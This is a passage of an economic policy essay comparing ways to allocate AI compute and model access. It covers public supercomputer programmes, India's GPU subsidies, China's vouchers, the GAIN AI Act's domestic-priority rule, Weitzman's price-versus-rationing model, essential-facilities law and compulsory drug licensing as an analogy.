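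Demand for free compute far exceeds supply. In three months, Sovereign AI, a British government fund for start-ups, received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total (*We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). The Isambard-AI supercomputer, which supplies the fund, could provide only about 48 million in a year even if every chip ran constantly. The government responded by doubling the compute available to start-ups the fund supports, each of which can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours (University of Bristol, *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*). In Canada's 2025 competition for public computing, 702 projects received on average 84% of the CPU time they requested but only 31% of the GPU time (Digital Research Alliance of Canada, 2025).

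These figures exaggerate need, since people ask for more when compute is free. Britain has one check on this. On an earlier route for innovators, UKRI, the national research funder, released the full award only after a new user showed that its plans worked at scale, for example by consuming at least 10,000 GPU-hours. The check catches teams that cannot use the chips, but a team could also run jobs merely to reach the number, just as airlines flew nearly empty planes to satisfy a similar rule.

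### India's reduced-price GPUs

India pays part of approved users' GPU rental bills instead of building most of the compute itself. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion, private companies bid to supply the GPUs at a low hourly price. By early 2026 companies had committed more than 38,000 GPUs, and *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reports a later rise to 62,000.

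The tenders produced an average price of ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, 42% below the market price, according to an official answer in India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha (2025). The personal site veda.ng, which collects the programme's published figures, lists an H100 at ₹153 an hour on demand, or less than $2. After the usual 40% subsidy, the user would pay about ₹92. The government advertises a rate of ₹65 (Press Information Bureau), which is consistent with the price of cheaper chips, or perhaps an average across all chips.

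Despite these prices, most of the chips had no users. Companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which the programme had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418 (22% of those committed), according to a letter to the providers reported by the *Economic Times* and cited by veda.ng. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. At about the same time, American providers were selling out of GPUs at much higher prices.

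| Programme | Compute on offer | Price to users | Demand, awards and use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, NAIRR pilot | public and donated capacity | free | over 800 projects since 2024 | up to 3 months |
| UK, large science projects, 2026 | 8 million GPU-hours | free for academics, part-funded for firms | separate start-up route: over 200 applications for 67 million GPU-hours | at least 5 weeks |
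| Canada, 2025 | 19,475 standard GPU units for a year | free | 702 projects, 31% of requested GPU time awarded | one round a year |
| India, early 2026 | over 38,000 GPUs | about 60% of the tender price | 22% of committed GPUs in use | slow, according to Telecom Live |

Other conditions also put users off. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant who says leases last at most seven days, which is risky for anyone adapting a model over several weeks. The head of a research centre told Singh that first-come, first-served allocation would favour institutions with skilled proposal writers. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small firms, and 36 to researchers and students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*.

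ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported a total of 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours by August, enough to run 38,000 chips for about ten days. The figure probably leaves out the largest users, because one start-up, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. The reported bill was ₹2.47 billion, of which the government covered 40%, although Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* had reported that developers of large models would pay nothing. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government may take 1 to 2% of the company in return for the subsidy.

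In October 2026 the government changed course. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) reports an official saying that India did not have enough demand, and that the government had accepted the providers' request to sell compute to anyone in the world at commercial rates. For the next 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of time in advance and allocate it as people apply. If all those chips were H100s at ₹140 an hour, round-the-clock use would cost ₹61 billion, nearly 60% of the mission's budget. Intel's cheaper Gaudi 2 chips, at ₹57 an hour, would cost ₹25 billion. The plan shifts the risk of unused capacity from providers to taxpayers and does nothing to speed up applications.

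Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the subsidy itself. He argues that competition will make compute cheaper anyway, so public money should pay for Indian-language data, which no foreign company will supply. The H100's hourly rental price rose in 2026, which does not support his prediction, though the compute needed for a given result keeps falling. The idle chips are better evidence for his case.

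### Vouchers and matching in China

Chinese local governments give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute, and have set up regional platforms that match buyers with data centres. A national plan would link national, regional and industry platforms so that buyers could search for available chips anywhere. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a platform that only introduces buyers and sellers is an information service, while one that sells and guarantees compute in its own name is a reseller and may need a telecoms licence.

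The effect of a voucher depends on whether chips are idle. Suppose a city has 400 chips, and users want 1,000 − 200 × p of them, where p is the hourly price they pay in dollars. All the chips are in use at $3. If every user receives a voucher for 40% of the bill, the rent rises to $5 and users still pay $3. Nobody gets an extra chip, and the providers keep the whole subsidy. Vouchers for universities alone would move chips to the universities by raising the rent for everyone else. If the city has plenty of idle chips, the rent need not rise, and the vouchers bring more of them into use. India avoids such rent increases by fixing the providers' price in the tender.

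### Domestic buyers first

A government can also leave sales to the market but decide who comes first. The US House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which Congress considered that year, would have done this for advanced chips. A company that wanted to sell such chips to China or another restricted country would first have had to advertise them to American buyers for at least 15 days. An American buyer who asked for them on the same terms, and took real steps to buy within 15 business days, would have gotten them. Officials could not have chosen among several American buyers.

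This right of first refusal would change little by itself, because an American buyer would have to match the foreign offer. A second, much stronger condition required the exporter to have no unfilled American orders for the same or a comparable chip, and no reason to expect any in the next twelve months. If a Chinese company offers 100 for a chip and an American customer is waiting to buy a similar one at 80, the American order blocks the more valuable sale. In a shortage almost every chip has a waiting list, so the condition would come close to a ban.

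Jim Banks, the senator behind the measure, called it "simply an American first amendment", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). His case is strongest when chipmakers keep their prices below what buyers would pay, because some buyers must then wait, and the government may reasonably prefer that foreign rivals do. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counters that the rule would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* adds that the Act would cover even older chips and resembled the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

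The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had urged Republican senators to drop it (Akin, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025), and Nvidia led lobbying against it. Congress removed it from the final bill. A milder version survives in the terms for H200 sales to China, which require the exporter to certify that the sales will not harm any American order. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

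### The poor laboratory and the rich firm

All these programmes rest on the belief that a price would send compute to the wrong people. Weitzman, whose comparison of caps and charges bears on permits, examined that belief in a 1977 paper, *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* In a simple version of his model, each user wants

chips = 20 + n − m × p

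Here p is the price, n is how far the user's need is above or below average, and m is how much a unit of money matters to the user. The average m is 1, and a rich firm has a low m.

Suppose a laboratory with m = 1.4 and a firm with m = 0.6 share 20 chips. The ideal division would depend only on need, and the market would produce it if both had m = 1. The price that sells all 20 chips is 10.

| | Ideal (lab, firm) | Market (lab, firm) | Equal shares (lab, firm) |
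|---|---|---|---|
| Needs differ widely (n = 5 and −5) | 15, 5 | 11, 9 | 10, 10 |
| Needs differ a little (n = 2 and −2) | 12, 8 | 8, 12 | 10, 10 |

When needs differ widely, the market is closer to the ideal, even though the laboratory is poor. When they differ only a little, the market gives the firm more chips than the laboratory, and equal shares do better. Weitzman measured each method by its average squared error, and the comparison comes down to

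advantage of the price = variance of n − p² × variance of m

The result is 25 − 16 = 9 in the first case and 4 − 16 = −12 in the second. Prices therefore meet needs better than rationing when needs differ widely and incomes are similar, but worse when incomes are very unequal. The formula assumes that poor users are no more likely than rich ones to have great needs.

Economists often reply that the government could give the laboratory money. If a grant brought both users to m = 1, the market would produce the ideal division in both cases, and nobody would have to judge how many chips each project needs. But the government would have to know whom to give the money to, and research grants take months. Public programmes instead try to improve on equal shares by having reviewers estimate n directly.

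Whether the government should allow resale depends on its goal. With equal shares and slightly different needs, the laboratory would sell its last chip for about 8.6 and the firm would pay 13.3, so both would gain from a trade even though the laboratory needs the chip more. The government should allow the sale if it wants to help the people in the laboratory, because they prefer the money, but forbid it if it wants the research, perhaps for the sake of future patients who have no part in the deal.

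A government can combine prices with rationing. In *Redistribution through Markets* (2021), Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour study how best to run a market when the organiser cannot see who is poor. They find that a single market price is best if inequality is mild. If buyers are very unequal, it can be better to let them choose between a high price that guarantees the good and a low price that gives only a chance of getting it.

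In a hypothetical allocation of 14 blocks of compute, ten firms would each pay up to 100 for one block and ten laboratories would each pay up to 40. At a single price of 40, the firms get ten blocks and the laboratories four. If buyers can instead choose between a guaranteed block at 55 and a lottery for the remaining blocks at 10, the firms choose the guarantee and each gain 45. A firm that switched to the lottery would have at best a 5 in 11 chance of gaining 90, worth about 41 on average. The laboratories enter the lottery, and four of them win.

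The blocks go to the same kinds of buyer as before, but each winning laboratory pays 30 less, each firm pays 15 more, and the seller's income rises from 560 to 590. The buyers sort themselves, so the scheme needs no forms or reviewers. However, the lottery ignores differences among the laboratories, so a hobby project can win a block over a cancer study. The scheme also fails if winners may resell, because the firms would then buy the blocks from them. India has gradually moved towards a similar mixture, with commercial rates for international users and a slow, low-priced queue for domestic users, although officials rather than buyers decide who may join the queue.

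### When the law requires a holder to supply

Compulsory access goes further, because the holder has to serve customers it would refuse. Competition law allows this in rare cases, under what American lawyers call the essential-facilities doctrine. In a 1983 case between the telephone companies MCI and AT&T, an appeals court required four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
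3. The monopolist denies the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The US Supreme Court has never endorsed the essential facilities doctrine. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and requires courts to regulate prices. European law is somewhat more open to access claims. Since the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a firm seeking access must normally show that access is indispensable, that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that firm, and that the owner has no objective justification for refusing. For intellectual property, the European court has also asked whether refusal blocks a new product that customers want.

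Few refusals to supply AI compute or model access would meet these tests. A startup that one cloud provider turns away can try another, even if all of them are expensive. Anthropic found other suppliers after Meta declined to supply it. The best models are harder to replace, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely, and European law does not treat a facility as indispensable merely because the alternatives are worse. A developer could also cite misuse as its reason for refusing.

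A 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court may matter for AI developers. It concerned Google's refusal to let an Italian charging app run on Android Auto, Google's software for car screens. The court held that a claimant need not prove that access is indispensable to its business if the dominant company developed its platform for others to use as well. Companies that sell model calls to thousands of software firms have opened their platforms in this way, so a dominant one that cut off a competitor would have less legal protection in Europe than a company that had never sold access. This gives cautious developers a reason not to sell any access to their best models.

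Courts can also impose access as a remedy. In September 2025 an American judge ordered Google, which had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. A technical committee helps decide who qualifies, partly on the basis of security. The government brought the case in October 2020, and Google has appealed.

### Setting the price

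A duty to supply means little without a price, since the holder could ask for a billion dollars. Regulators of electricity and telephone networks usually start from cost:

price = (depreciation + allowed return + running costs) ÷ hours sold

Suppose an AI chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and building, and lasts five years. Each year, depreciation is $8,000, a 10% return on the average remaining value is $2,000, and running costs are $3,000. The hourly price that covers these costs is $1.86 if the owner rents the chip out 80% of the time and $2.97 at 50%. The regulator therefore has to forecast demand, and the owner has an incentive to forecast low because that raises the price.

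If the market rent is $2.70, a regulated price of $1.86 leaves more people wanting chips than the owner can supply, so the regulator must also decide who gets them first. Running one more request on a model costs little, and most of the expense is in training, including failed runs. A price that covers only the running cost would ruin the developer, while one that covers everything requires the regulator to judge which failed runs were reasonable.

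Another method sets the access price to compensate the holder for the customers it loses. In the earlier example of identical services, the developer sells at 60 and each unit costs it 20, so it loses 40 in profit on every customer who leaves. The regulator adds that 40 to the cost of supply and sets the access price at 60. The developer then loses nothing by supplying its rival, and a rival will enter only if it can do some part of the job at lower cost. But customers still pay about 60, so the method protects the profit that people complained about.

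Regulated prices can also deter building, even when they allow a fair return on every finished project. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and will earn 180 if demand is strong or 40 if it is weak, with equal chances. The average income is 110, so a company would build it. If the regulator limits income to 120 when demand is strong, a 20% return, the average falls to 80 and no company would build it. The limit would have to be at least 160 for the company to break even on average. The problem is especially serious for chips, because they age quickly and demand for them is hard to predict. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller (2012) studied European telephone companies over about ten years and found that stricter access rules were associated with lower investment.

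### Licences for medicines

Medicine patents are a well-documented case of voluntary and compulsory access existing side by side. A patent holder can choose to license other manufacturers. Under world trade rules, a government can also license them without the holder's consent, usually after an attempt to negotiate, and the holder must receive adequate compensation.

Voluntary licences have reached the most people. The Medicines Patent Pool, which the United Nations-backed agency Unitaid founded in 2010, negotiates licences with drug companies and passes them on to generic manufacturers. In 2014 it obtained a licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir. By 2017 generic companies were offering a daily pill that combined dolutegravir with two other drugs for about $75 per person per year, and by 2023 the price was below $45. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that generic companies signed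 many more licences once a drug entered the pool, though the effect on sales was smaller.

The holder decides who benefits from a voluntary licence. When Gilead licensed its hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir to Indian manufacturers in 2014, the licence covered 91 countries but left out Malaysia and many other middle-income countries, where Gilead hoped to charge more. Gilead added Malaysia in August 2017, when the Malaysian government was already considering a compulsory licence. The government still issued one the following month.

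Compulsory licences can cut prices sharply. In 2007 Merck was charging Brazil $1.59 a pill for the HIV drug efavirenz and offered a 30% discount. Brazil instead issued a licence and imported generic pills from India for about 45 cents. In 2012 India licensed Natco to make Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar, after officials found that Bayer was supplying only about 2% of the patients who needed it. The monthly price fell from about ₹280,000 to under ₹9,000, and Natco paid Bayer a 6% royalty.

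Compulsory licences do not always get the lowest price. Reed Beall, Randall Kuhn and Amir Attaran (2015) compared 30 cases of compulsory licences for HIV drugs with the prices international agencies were paying at the time. The licensed drug was more expensive in 19 of them, often by over 25%. A small country that makes its own version lacks the scale of an Indian factory that supplies a hundred countries. Patent holders can also retaliate. After Thailand issued a compulsory licence for one of Abbott's HIV drugs in 2007, Abbott withdrew applications to sell seven new medicines there.

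Compulsory licensing seems to have harmed research less than drug companies feared, at least where the licensed market was small. Studies of older compulsory licences even found gains. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena (2012) showed that American chemical inventions rose by about 20% in fields where the United States had licensed German patents after the First World War. Martin Watzinger and colleagues (2020) studied a 1956 settlement that forced the Bell telephone company to license its patents without charge. Innovation increased in other industries but not in telephone equipment, where Bell could still shut out competitors by other means.

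Compulsory licensing of medicines is a fair guide to compulsory access to copies of AI models, but a poor one to compute. Another factory can make a drug without reducing the patent holder's supply, whereas computing capacity given to one user is unavailable to others. Even for models, the comparison is imperfect. A drug licence reaches countries that bring the patent holder little income, whereas compulsory access to a leading AI model would probably serve competitors in the developer's main market, where the loss of profit is largest. Models also carry a risk of criminal misuse that cancer drugs do not, and a government that forced a developer to hand over model weights could not withdraw them from a licensee that turned out to be careless.

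### The routes compared

| | Voluntary sale | Public provision | Subsidised purchase | Domestic priority | Compulsory access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | buyers who can pay and whom the holder accepts | applicants whom reviewers choose | approved users who can pay the rest | domestic buyers, then others | those whom the law or a court names |
| Price | negotiated or posted | usually zero | market or tender price less a subsidy | the seller's own | set or reviewed by an authority |
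| Speed | hours to months, if chips are free | about five weeks to three months | quick in principle, slow in India | a short delay for each foreign sale | years for a first case |
| Screening of harmful users | the holder's checks, plus export law | identity and project checked before the award | eligibility checks | nationality only | the holder must justify each refusal |
| Incentive to build | strong | depends on public budgets | strong if the state guarantees demand | weaker if foreign sales fall | weak unless the price allows for failures |
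| Lobbying | over export rules | over favoured fields and regions | over tender terms and eligibility | intense, as with the GAIN AI Act | over the price and who qualifies |

The strongest argument for voluntary sale is that it works quickly and pays for itself. SpaceX supplied Anthropic with a whole data centre within about a month, and no official had to decide whether Claude's customers deserved it. Income from such sales also finances new chips, which no public programme does on the same scale. Even in the rationing model, prices work better than rationing when needs differ widely, and compute needs range from one chip to hundreds of thousands.

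Supporters of public provision can point to the medical research group, which any richer buyer can outbid. A review panel can see the value of the group's work, and also learns who the users are and what they plan to do. Public provision also gives some protection against foreign decisions. Customers abroad could do nothing about the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, while Isambard-AI's users kept their machine. Their independence is only partial, however, because Isambard-AI runs on American chips and Britain reserves the right to pause access for urgent national needs.

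Subsidies let users choose their supplier and let a government help without building its own infrastructure. They suit a country with idle chips and users who can't afford them. India seems to be such a country, and its difficulties come more from seven-day leases and slow approvals than from the idea of subsidies. A domestic priority rule costs the government almost nothing, and it is easiest to defend when the seller's low prices have caused the shortage.

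The case for compulsory access is strongest when a single holder controls something nobody can replace and its refusal to supply harms customers. In the example of identical services, customers would gain more from a forced sale than the two firms would lose. No voluntary fee could bring about that sale, and neither a subsidy nor a public supercomputer would give the competitor the model it lacks. But a duty to supply would also make it harder to keep dangerous users out. A developer can now reject a doubtful applicant without giving a reason. Under the duty, it would have to persuade an authority that it refused because of safety and not competition, when often both would be reasons.
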